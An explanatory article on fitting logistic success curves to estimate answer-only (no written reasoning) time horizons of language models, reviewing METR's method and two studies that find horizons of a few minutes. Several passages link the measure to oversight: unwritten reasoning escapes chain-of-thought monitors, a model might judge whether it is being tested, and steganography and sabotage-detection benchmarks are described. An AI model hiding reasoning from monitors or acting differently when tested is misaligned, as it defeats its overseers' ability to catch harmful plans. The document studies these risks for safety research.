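# Fitting Success Curves to Estimate Short Time Horizons for Answer-Only Language Model Responses

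## What an answer-only time horizon measures

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Recent models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, and researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. An evaluator can also require the model to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning first. Such an answer is an *answer-only response*, which many papers call "no-CoT", short for "no chain of thought".

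An answer-only *time horizon* measures how hard a question a model can manage when it must answer immediately, expressed as the time the question takes a person. A horizon of three minutes means that the model is right about half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, gives a horizon of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of 2026. Earlier models have shorter horizons. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a much longer one.

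### From one problem to a curve

A school mathematics competition might open by asking how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. A person with a pencil finds 66 multiples of 3 and 40 multiples of 5, notices that both counts include the 13 multiples of 15, and works out 200 − 66 − 40 + 13 = 107. A model that may use its chain of thought writes much the same steps. In the answer-only version, it has to produce "107" straight after the question, so any counting has to happen inside the network, in the layers of arithmetic that turn the text so far into the next token.

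Researchers often describe this as reasoning in a single forward pass, meaning one pass through those layers. That description is imprecise because many answers run to several tokens, each with its own pass. Forkast also reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which generally means running the text through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. "Answer-only" is the safer term because it refers only to what the model writes.

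To get models to give only an answer, Ward and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and constrained the output format. A follow-up on most of the same benchmarks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, describes an instruction to give the final answer as the first token and stop, along with a check that the model had used no hidden reasoning tokens. Ward and colleagues point out that a forced short answer may be an odd situation for a model trained to reason at length. If this hurts the model's performance, the measured horizon would be too low.

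A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task, and it ends in a pass or a fail. An answer of 106 to the divisibility problem is a fail, even if the hidden computation was nearly right. Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and evaluators often repeat each task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made about eight runs per model on each task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons. If a model passes the divisibility problem on five of eight runs, that is fair evidence about this problem but rather weak evidence about others of the same length, since the next one might require a piece of geometry that the model gets wrong all eight times.

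*Human time* is the time a person of stated skill needs to solve the task. The skill must be stated because it affects the time. A practised competitor might finish the divisibility problem in a minute, while an adult who has forgotten to add back the double-counted numbers might need five. The differences can be larger in software. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on issues from METR's own code as the programmers who maintained it. For their main results, they timed skilled professionals who knew the field but had not seen the task, and averaged only the successful attempts. Ward and colleagues define human time as the average for a person with a calculator, paper and pencil, and no access to a language model.

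That definition allows the person to write things down but doesn't allow the model to, so human time serves only as a rating of how difficult a task is.

With a few hundred tasks of different lengths, an evaluator can plot how often a model passes against how long people need. Pass rates are high for short tasks and fall as tasks get longer. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success between tasks, which is a strong relation for such a crude measure of difficulty. A model's *success curve* is a smooth line fitted to this plot that gives its probability of success as a function of human time. Evaluators usually fit it by logistic regression, a standard method for pass-or-fail data. The *50 percent horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The *80 percent horizon* is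 defined the same way at 80 percent and is always shorter.

If the divisibility problem is a two-minute problem and the model's 50 percent horizon is three minutes, the model's chance of solving it, according to the curve, is somewhat better than even. How much better depends on how steeply the curve falls.

### Why the time scale is logarithmic

A success curve shows human time on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling takes up the same width. The step from five seconds to ten seconds is as wide as the step from five minutes to ten minutes. This matches how difficulty seems to grow, since five extra seconds double the length of a five-second question but hardly change a five-minute one.

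The range of task lengths makes a logarithmic axis close to unavoidable. The tasks in Kwa and colleagues' collection take a person anywhere from one second to thirty hours. On a linear axis eighteen centimetres long, tasks under a minute would all fall within the first tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis, the range from one second to one minute covers nearly six of about seventeen doublings, which is enough room to see what a weak model can do.

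People's times also differ more by ratios than by fixed amounts, which affects how to average them. If one person solves a problem in one minute and another in four, the ordinary mean is two and a half minutes, while the geometric mean, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is two. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean. In a later note for METR on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors estimated that the ordinary mean would have raised the average times by about 25 percent.

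The uncertainty in a horizon is therefore multiplicative. "Three minutes, give or take a factor of two" means between one and a half and six minutes.

### What a three-minute horizon does not mean

A three-minute horizon refers to how long a person takes, not how long the model works. A model that answers the divisibility problem without writing anything finishes almost immediately. The METR note likewise warns that readers often mistake a software agent's horizon for the length of time it can work on its own. The note interprets a horizon as the amount of serial human labor that the model can replace with a 50 percent chance of success, and adds that when models do solve a task, they are usually much faster than people.

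The number also does not show that the network did the equivalent of three minutes of human thought. Some questions take a person a while because the person has to work out an answer the model has memorized. Ward and colleagues accept that their benchmarks include factual recall, and regard their overall figure as a good but imperfect gauge of reasoning. That seems fair, as long as nobody treats the minutes as a literal amount of hidden thinking.

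A model with a three-minute horizon can still fail at shorter tasks, though people often assume it can do them all. On the fitted curve, it fails half the time on three-minute tasks and less often, but still sometimes, on one-minute tasks. The curve also averages over very different kinds of tasks. The GPT-6 Astra follow-up fitted separate curves to separate benchmarks and found horizons from about 15 seconds, on the arithmetic grid puzzles called KenKen, to about 2.6 hours, on a test in which the model has to detect sabotage from a record of another AI's actions. The same post puts Astra's overall horizon at very roughly 15 to 40 minutes. A KenKen that takes a person one minute is far shorter than that, so anyone relying on the overall figure would badly overestimate Astra's chance of solving it. Astra solved only 15 percent of the KenKen puzzles.

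A horizon therefore depends on the model, the tasks, the group of people used for comparison and the working conditions. Working conditions can affect it greatly. METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. GPT-5.5 is newer, but its three-minute horizon is much shorter because METR's agents could write, run programs and correct their mistakes. The tasks also differ, so the ratio of the two horizons has no clear meaning.

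### Where the measure came from

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tests AI models for capabilities that could become dangerous. METR (2026) dates its first time-horizon dataset to March 2025. At the time, test scores had no common unit. Older models scored zero on a benchmark hard enough to challenge the newest model, and within a year or two the newest models had nearly perfect scores on it, so no single test could compare GPT-2, from 2019, with the models of 2025. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the earlier proposal to describe AI capabilities by how long tasks take humans, which they turned into a procedure and applied to 170 tasks. These ranged from picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a financial program with specialised code (eight hours).

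The statistics come from item response theory, a method from psychological testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale and infers a question's difficulty from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues kept the curve but replaced the inferred difficulty with the time people take to complete a task. A horizon in minutes is easier to grasp than an abstract ability score, but it is only as accurate as the timings. Kwa and colleagues found 50 percent horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with a doubling roughly every seven months.

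All of that work concerned agents, which are models with software that lets them act step by step and see the results. In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied the method to competition mathematics with no tools and no written reasoning. Ward and colleagues, with Greenblatt among the co-authors, extended the work in 2026 to 43 benchmarks and 14 models. By September, OpenAI had included the measure in its own safety documentation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an answer-only mathematics horizon of about half an hour, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a warning that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

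Safety researchers want to know a model's answer-only time horizon because it bears on how well they can monitor the model. One of the main ways to catch a model planning something harmful is to have a human or automated monitor read its chain of thought, and a monitor can't read reasoning the model never writes down. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to judge whether it is being tested, but is probably too little for long-term scheming. They state that the horizon measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and is not evidence that current models hide any.

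### The trouble with short tasks

METR built its method to follow a trend across several orders of magnitude, so measurements at the bottom of the scale could be rough. According to the METR note, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the trend comes out much the same. Roughness matters more for an answer-only horizon of a few minutes or less, because the tasks that METR could treat roughly are a large part of the evidence for it.

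Few tasks are this short. The same note explains that benchmark developers, including METR, mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, so hardly anyone has a reason to write ten-second questions. METR had to make its own set of 66 single-step software tasks, which take one to thirty seconds, and the note rates their quality below that of some easy benchmarks in other fields. The next suite starts at one minute, which leaves a gap between thirty seconds and a minute, and Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between the tasks on either side of it. To estimate a three-minute horizon well, an evaluator needs to know how the model performs on tasks of twenty seconds, forty seconds and ten minutes.

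Timings in seconds are also hard to trust. In the question about the shell script, reading the four file names and choosing one must take up most of the three seconds. A one-second hesitation would add a third to that time but would barely change the time for an eight-hour task. Where Ward and colleagues had neither existing timings nor small trials of their own, they used estimates from a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they gave measured human times as examples. An estimator that mistakes a five-second question for a ten-second one is off by a factor of two, which is as large an error on the logarithmic scale as mistaking one hour of work for two.

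A model can also pass a short question by guessing. A random guess at the divisibility problem would almost never be 107, but many short questions are multiple choice, and a model that picked among the four file names at random would pass a quarter of its runs. This *guess floor* keeps the success rate above zero on the longest questions, where a simple logistic curve falls toward zero. On a yes-or-no question the floor is 50 percent, so a model that only guessed would already succeed at the rate that defines the horizon.

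## How a logistic curve is fitted to pass and fail results

Guessing, uncertain timings and a shortage of short tasks all complicate a fit, so this first example leaves them out. Suppose an evaluator has 120 questions with numerical answers that nobody could guess, and knows exactly how long each one takes a person. The questions take 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 minutes, with 20 questions at each length. A model answers every question once, with no written reasoning. It gets 18, 15, 12, 8, 5 and 2 right, from the shortest group to the longest.

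In this invented set, the model solves 60 percent of the two-minute questions and 40 percent of the four-minute ones, so its 50 percent horizon should lie between two and four minutes. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.83 minutes. In real data, a model might do better at four minutes than at two because the four-minute questions happen to suit it, and the two groups nearest to 50 percent would then be a poor guide to the horizon. A fitted curve uses all 120 results rather than only those two groups.

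### The equation

Kwa and colleagues give the probability *p* that a model passes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and β are fitted for each model. The logarithms are natural. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.88 at x = 2 and about 0.12 at x = −2.

The number *h* is the 50 percent horizon. When a task's human time is exactly *h*, the two logarithms cancel and β multiplies zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 whatever the value of β. The probability is above one half on shorter tasks, where the difference of logarithms is positive, and below one half on longer ones.

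The equation is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1. In this form the equation becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

The earlier divisibility problem took a person two minutes. If a model has a three-minute horizon and β is 1, its odds of solving that problem are 3 to 2, or 60 percent. If β is 2, the odds are 9 to 4, or 69 percent. β controls how quickly success changes as task length moves away from the horizon. Once *h* and β are known, the same equation gives the horizon for any success rate, including 80 percent.

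### The slope per doubling

The natural logarithm of human time rises by one when the time grows by a factor of about 2.72, but doublings are easier to interpret. Each doubling raises the logarithm by ln 2, or about 0.693. Multiplying β by 0.693 therefore gives the *slope*, which is how much the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) fall with each doubling of human time. In the running example, β is about 1.18, so the slope is about 0.82 and each doubling divides the odds of success by about 2.3.

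The curve falls fastest at the horizon, where doubling the task length lowers the predicted pass rate by roughly a quarter of the slope, or about 20 percentage points in the running example. Far from the horizon, a doubling lowers it by only a few points because the model already passes nearly all tasks or nearly none.

Comparing slopes between sources requires knowing which of the two numbers each one reports. Hilton points out in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* that METR's code uses base-2 logarithms, so its raw coefficients are already slopes per doubling. Hilton ran that code on 14 language models and converted the results to values of β, which ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5. The running example is slightly steeper than any of these. According to METR, its fits until March 2026 included a penalty term that made every curve a little too shallow.

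Hilton also offers a reason to expect a logistic curve. Suppose a task is as hard as its hardest step, and longer tasks have more steps. The task gets one random number for each step, the model gets some other number of draws, and the model passes if its highest number is above the task's highest. With three draws for the model and two for the task, each of the five numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the model passes three times in five. If the number of steps is proportional to human time, this game produces exactly the equation above, with β equal to 1.

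Most of the fitted β values are a little below 1. Hilton expects this, because noise in the human times would flatten the curve. The game is crude, and Hilton notes that it ignores failures on the easier steps. Still, it gives a reason beyond statistical convention to use a logistic curve, and a rough idea of what β to expect.

### From runs to a best curve

The evaluator first scores each run as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Scoring a question with a numerical answer requires only an answer key. Some software tasks produce a graded score, so Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark for those tasks that represented human performance.

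The next step is to average each task's results across runs. A model that solves the divisibility problem on five of eight runs has an observed success rate, *S*, of 0.625 on that task. Averaging keeps a task from having more influence just because it was run more often.

Repeated runs of the same model on the same task mostly agree with each other. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's runs on a task were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60 percent expected if each run had been an independent draw from the fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and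 had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent success rate is therefore largely a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

New questions add more evidence than extra runs, but they add less if they closely resemble the old questions. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, grouped by similarity into about 80 *task families* of one to 20 tasks each. The fit gives each task a weight, *w*, of one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between weights of 1, which would treat the family as 16 separate pieces of evidence, and weights of 1/16, which would treat it as one.

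Statistical theory gives no special reason to use the square root, and Nguyen and Fithian call this kind of weighting a heuristic. The choice seems to matter little for METR's data, since dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10 percent in METR's tests. In the running example, every question is its own family, so all the weights are 1. If the twenty 16-minute questions had all been KenKen puzzles, each would have had a weight of 0.22, and the horizon would have moved from 2.83 to 2.87 minutes. The shift is small because the results at 16 minutes already lie close to the curve. A large family with results far from the curve would change the horizon more.

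The last step is to find the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. The probability that a curve gives to the results is its *likelihood*. Multiplying many probabilities together produces tiny numbers, so statisticians add up their logarithms instead:

log-likelihood = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. For each task, *p* is the curve's prediction and *S* is the observed success rate. Suppose the curve predicts a 69 percent chance of success on a question that the model tries once. A pass adds ln 0.69, or −0.37, to the total, and a fail adds ln 0.31, or −1.17. Every contribution is negative, and the best curve has the total closest to zero.

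No simple formula gives the best values of *h* and β, so a computer adjusts them until the total stops improving. It fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model to a study does not change the earlier horizons.

For the running example, predicting 50 percent on every question gives a total of −83.2. The best-fitting curve has a horizon of 2.83 minutes and a β of 1.18, and its total is −62.5. A curve with the same slope and a horizon of four minutes has a total of −64.2, which is not much worse, so the horizon estimate is still quite uncertain with 120 questions.

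| Human time | Questions solved | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 18 of 20 | 90% | 88.6% |
| 1 minute | 15 of 20 | 75% | 77.4% |
| 2 minutes | 12 of 20 | 60% | 60.1% |
| 4 minutes | 8 of 20 | 40% | 39.9% |
| 8 minutes | 5 of 20 | 25% | 22.6% |
| 16 minutes | 2 of 20 | 10% | 11.4% |

Readers can check any row by hand. For one-minute questions, the fitted odds of passing are 2.83 to the power 1.18, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77 percent. The largest gap between the observed and fitted rates is 2.4 percentage points, or about half a question in a group of twenty. The fitted rates add up to 60 expected passes, exactly the number the model achieved. These totals always match for the best-fitting curve when the weights are equal, even if the fitted rates for individual groups are far from the observed rates.

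The total is the logarithm of a probability only if all the weights are 1 and the runs are independent. Nguyen and Fithian say the independence assumption is "certainly wrong" for METR's data, as the unanimous runs show. They add that this doesn't necessarily make the fitted curve wrong. But anyone who counts every run as independent evidence will be too sure of the result.

### Why a confident wrong prediction costs so much

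When a model fails a task, the fit adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the curve's predicted probability of success. The penalty is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50 percent chance of success, 2.3 at 90 percent, 4.6 at 99 percent, and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, because a failure would be impossible if success were certain.

Raising a prediction from 90 to 99.9 percent improves the total by only 0.1 for each pass but worsens it by 4.6 for each failure, so it takes about 44 passes to make up for one failure.

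A steeper curve fits the running example worse. If the slope rises from 0.82 to 2 per doubling while the horizon stays at 2.83 minutes, the curve predicts 99.3 percent success on half-minute questions, of which the model missed two. Those two failures contribute −10.0 to the log-likelihood, compared with −4.3 on the best curve. Similar losses elsewhere bring the total to −80.7, hardly better than predicting 50 percent for every question.

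METR describes the same effect in its software results. If a model passes only 90 percent of a group of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9 percent, this alone can make the whole curve shallower. The curve has just one β, so adjusting it to fit failures on very short tasks also changes the predictions for long ones.

It is reasonable to penalize a curve that predicts one failure in a thousand when the observed rate is one in ten. But some failures have little to do with difficulty, for example when the model misreads the required answer format. The fit still attributes these failures to human time, because that is the equation's only explanatory variable.

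### Human time in place of learned difficulty

In item response theory, which was the starting point for this method, nobody needs to time the questions. The standard two-parameter model is

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A computer learns all three at once from the results.

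With the logarithm of human time in place of *b*, ability θ becomes the logarithm of the horizon, which is why the result comes out in minutes. Kwa and colleagues also moved the slope, so that each model has its own and all questions share it. With far fewer models than tasks, this leaves fewer numbers to estimate. (METR's later tests found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen task families better still.)

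Using human times in place of estimated difficulties gives the horizon familiar units and also lets an evaluator fit one for a single model. In ordinary item response theory, one model's score can depend on which other models were tested, because their results help to set the difficulties. A horizon depends only on the model's own results and the human times.

The drawback is that the fit must treat two three-minute questions as equally hard, even if one asks for a memorised fact and the other for a long calculation. Item response theory would soon reveal the difference, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the results. GPT-6 Astra's horizons vary widely across benchmarks, which suggests that this drawback matters a good deal for answer-only responses.

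*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well human time stands in for difficulty by fitting the two-parameter model to METR's tasks together with four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, the learned difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the fitted line accounted for 81 percent of the variation. The paper then used this line to estimate human times from model results alone. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the recorded times.

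Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary with task length along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, though close to straight elsewhere. For the models in METR's data, a 20-minute software task was hardly more difficult than a three-minute one. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a relation that spans a few seconds to 30 hours can be strong overall and still be flat over part of that range.

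Recent answer-only horizons fall in the range the flat piece covers. METR's tasks are software tasks that models attempt with tools and written reasoning, so answer-only questions may behave differently. But a strong relation over the whole scale is not enough to show that the equation works at three minutes.

### What the equation assumes

The central assumption is that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises, so the equation can't represent a plateau like the one Nguyen and Fithian found. A logistic curve fitted to such data keeps falling through the flat part, which makes its predictions too high on one side and too low on the other.

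The horizon is also meaningful only if success falls as human time increases. If a model solved 60 percent of questions at every length, the best β would shrink toward zero and *h* would grow without limit. The fitting software might still report a horizon, but it would be meaningless. A milder form of this problem can occur when the questions' human times differ too little for any decline to show.

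The equation requires success to approach 100 percent on very short tasks and zero on very long ones. The curve for the running example predicts 99.8 percent on a one-second question and 0.2 percent on an eight-hour one. A model that misreads one question in fifty will never reach 99.8 percent, and correct guesses keep its success rate from falling to 0.2 percent.

Item response theory has a three-parameter version that adds a probability of guessing correctly. Kwa and colleagues set that probability to zero, even though some of their shortest tasks were multiple choice. They report that this affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, since later models passed nearly all of these tasks. An evaluator who uses multiple-choice questions near a three-minute horizon can't justify setting the probability to zero on the same grounds.

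Finally, the equation treats every human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026) points this out about METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The times in the running example are exact by construction. But if the half-minute questions really took people a minute, the 20 results in that group would be plotted one doubling too far to the left, and *h* and β would be fitted to the wrong difficulty.

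## The published answer-only horizons and the data behind them

Two studies supply most of the published answer-only horizons. Both fitted the logistic curve described above and estimated horizons of about three minutes for the best models of their time. This agreement provides less confirmation than the studies' different questions and human times would suggest, mainly because of how each study got its data.

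### Competition mathematics

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a 50 percent horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

The questions were 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a recent university-run tournament. Better-known problems were useless. On past papers from the AIME, a three-hour American contest for students who did well in an earlier round, and on two other popular sets, Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 percent right without writing any reasoning, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model working out the answers should do worse on harder problems, so this suggests that it had memorised them.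 On the 907 problems, the success rate fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Most of these problems probably appear in the training text too, but seldom with the answer next to the question.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate, with reasoning allowed, how long each problem would take the median AIME participant, and no people were timed. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable, but Greenblatt said that real human timings would be better. The same model also took the test, so its estimates may partly reflect how easy the problems are for it. In that case, its success would follow the estimated times more closely than it would follow real ones.

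The prompt contained ten solved examples and ended with "Answer:", so the model wrote its answer immediately. Some versions also repeated the problem several times. Repeating the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, as did adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after it. These are still answer-only responses, because the model writes nothing before its answer. But the network does some computation at every token of the prompt, so extra text probably lets it do more computation before answering. Changing the sentence that introduced the numbers made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the model simply treated them as a hint to be careful.

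The 3.5-minute figure almost certainly comes from prompts with repeats, because Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes when given five repeats. For models that benefited from repeats, the horizon grew by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, so the horizon for Opus 4.5 without repeats would be about 2.7 minutes. Weaker models gained little or nothing, so a trend line that uses repeats wherever they help will be slightly steeper than one that never uses them. The trend also depends on which models are included in the fit, and the data had too few very short problems to give a usable horizon for the weakest models.

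### Forty-three benchmarks

Mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, and models get a lot of training in it. Ward and colleagues, from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and three partner groups, tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on a much broader set of 43 benchmarks. These include mathematics, coding, general knowledge and the use of software tools. Some test safety-related skills, such as steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text).

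Some of these benchmarks require long answers or many steps, which lets a model reason in its output. For example, a model told to write only code can work through the problem in the code's comments. The main fit therefore uses only benchmarks with short answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes 32 of these for GPT-5.5 and lists the model's scores on nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 got 100 percent on arithmetic, 64 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, 39 percent on competition mathematics, 3 percent on KenKen and 1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles.

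Every benchmark has the same total weight in the fit, however many questions it contains. The smallest short-answer benchmark in the Astra follow-up has 36 questions and the largest has 5,250, so one question in the smallest counts as much as 146 in the largest. Under METR's square-root rule, it would count as much as 12. Equal weights keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the fit, but they make the horizon depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. Adding a small benchmark on an unusual skill changes the result as much as adding one with thousands of arithmetic problems.

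Ward and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 373 days. Refitting on resampled data gave them a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 20 at the fast end of that interval and about two at the slow end.

Dropping any single model, adding the longer tasks, or using only questions with measured human times left the central estimate of the doubling time roughly the same. Separate fits for each subject gave doubling times between 246 and 387 days. However, one reader pointed out in a forum comment that with only measured times, the interval widens to 166–1,883 days (under six months to more than five years).

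For comparison, the same post gives a doubling time of 182 days for software agents that are allowed to write out their reasoning. The two trends rose at a similar rate until GPT-4, released in 2023, and then separated. Ward and colleagues attribute the gap to written reasoning, which they think accounts for most of the gains since GPT-4. They extend their own trend to forecast an answer-only horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

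### Reasoning tokens in place of minutes

Human times are the weakest input to these fits, so Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. They measured each question's difficulty by how much written reasoning o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, needed to solve it. The model tried each question eight times, and its difficulty was the fewest reasoning tokens used in a successful attempt. They excluded questions that o3-mini failed all eight times.

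The rest of the method is the same, except that the fit uses the logarithm of the token count instead of human time. If o3-mini's shortest successful attempt at a question took 400 tokens and another attempt took 900, the fit would place the question at 400. For GPT-5.5, the curve crosses 50 percent at about 1,500 tokens. The token horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval from 341 to 571 days.

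At GPT-5.5's level, a minute of human time therefore corresponds to about 500 of o3-mini's tokens. The two doubling times are close, which is useful evidence for the trend because errors in the human times can't have produced the token result. But both fits use the same questions and model answers, so the token fit doesn't help if the benchmarks are a poor sample.

The narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate, because the analysis allows for uncertainty in the human times but treats the token counts as exact. Each count is the minimum over eight attempts, so it depends on luck, especially on a multiple-choice question, where one attempt may stop early and guess correctly. Token counts also reflect what is hard for o3-mini, which may differ from what is hard for other models or for people.

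Dropping the questions that o3-mini never solved removes some of the hardest ones. Ward and colleagues say that models answering without reasoning rarely solved these questions, so leaving them out makes models look somewhat better on hard questions than they are. The problem could grow with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which may well solve some questions that o3-mini can't.

### High success at one hour, low success at five minutes

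A reader of the study noticed that models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did well on questions that take humans under a minute or about an hour, but badly on questions that take around five minutes. A logistic curve can't fit this dip in the plot of success against human time.

Another reader traced the recovery to SHADE-Arena, which supplied all the data above half an hour in the main fit. In SHADE-Arena, the model has to spot sabotage in a record of another AI's work. The score is the share of sabotage the model catches while keeping false alarms to about 1.5 percent of harmless records. GPT-5.5 caught 56 percent when it saw only the other AI's actions, and 99 percent when it could also read that AI's reasoning.

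A likely explanation is that people need an hour for this task mainly because they have to read a long record, which a language model takes in all at once. Human time would then be a poor measure of how much reasoning the answer requires.

Suppose the evaluator adds twenty questions from such a task to the running example, each taking a person 64 minutes, and the model gets 12 of them right. The fitted horizon rises from 2.8 to about 5 minutes and the slope drops from 0.82 to 0.30 per doubling, even though the model's results on the original 120 questions haven't changed. The new curve is also wrong at both ends. It predicts 73 percent success on half-minute questions, where the model got 90 percent, and 25 percent on the 64-minute questions, where it got 60 percent.

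The authors replied that their full collection has many tasks longer than half an hour, but they had left most of these out of the main fit because the tasks require long answers. Including them raised the horizons of the newest models and slightly shortened the doubling time. The authors also refitted the trend with each benchmark left out in turn. SHADE-Arena was among the few with a strong effect, but the doubling time and its uncertainty stayed much the same. Because the analysis allows for errors in the human times, some questions with estimates under half an hour count as longer than that in some of the resampled fits.

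The second reader accepted that the trend was fairly stable but still had concerns about the long end. The collection contains two closely related versions of the SHADE-Arena test, so leaving out one benchmark at a time always keeps at least one of them. The extra long tasks are mostly ones where a model can hide reasoning in its output. Resampling also can't reveal what the collection lacks. The reader argued that if a third of the benchmarks tested baseball players' birthdays, a model that memorised birthdays would appear to have made a large and statistically solid advance in reasoning.

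The paper's checks mostly concern the doubling time, and they are fairly convincing on that point. The three-minute horizon is less well supported. An error that lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so a stable trend is not evidence that the three-minute figure is right. The Astra follow-up reports an interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5's horizon. The second reader estimated that the questions with the most influence on that horizon take one to three minutes, and noted that many of the benchmarks in that range have no measured human times.

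### How far the two studies agree

| | Greenblatt | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Questions | 907 competition mathematics problems | 43 benchmarks, with short answers only in the main fit |
| Person for comparison | Median AIME participant | Average person with calculator, paper and pencil |
| Source of human times | Estimates by Claude Opus 4.5 | Measurements for some, estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest |
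| 50 percent horizon | 3.5 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Doubling time | About 9 months | 373 days (167 to 691) |

The doubling times are compatible. Nine months is about 274 days, well inside the wider study's interval and within its range for separate subjects.

The horizons are harder to compare because the two studies measure human time differently. AIME participants are among the best school mathematicians in the United States. A problem that takes one of them 3.5 minutes would take an average adult much longer, if the adult could solve it at all. Opus 4.5's horizon on these problems would be well above 3.5 minutes if it were based on average adults' times, and the two results would no longer match.

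Greenblatt is an author of both studies, and the wider one includes 897 competition problems from Greenblatt's collection as a benchmark. Both studies use Claude models to estimate many of their human completion times, so they may share errors.

On the shared problems, GPT-5.5 got 39 percent right, according to the Astra follow-up, while Opus 4.5 had scored 45 percent without repeats. For Opus 4.5, a gain of six percentage points lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3. A drop of six points from Opus 4.5's 2.7 minutes would therefore put GPT-5.5 at about two minutes on Greenblatt's scale, though this estimate is rough because the prompts differed. Still, GPT-5.5, with its published horizon of three minutes, did worse on the same mathematics than the older Opus 4.5, with its 3.5 minutes. GPT-5.5's three minutes is an average over dozens of benchmarks, most of them unrelated to competition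 mathematics.

GPT-5.5's interval is so wide that even a perfect comparison would prove little. A result of one minute or twenty in the second study would also have been consistent with the first. Together, the two studies support a horizon of a few minutes for the best models of late 2025 and early 2026, but they are not precise enough to distinguish two minutes from six.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

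The UK AI Security Institute measured the answer-only horizons of two newer OpenAI models on competition mathematics. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, they were 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute had limited testing time, and its warning about problems seen in training applies here too. If the figures are accurate, the horizon grew by a factor of 8.6, or about three doublings, which would have taken about three years at the rate of the earlier trend.

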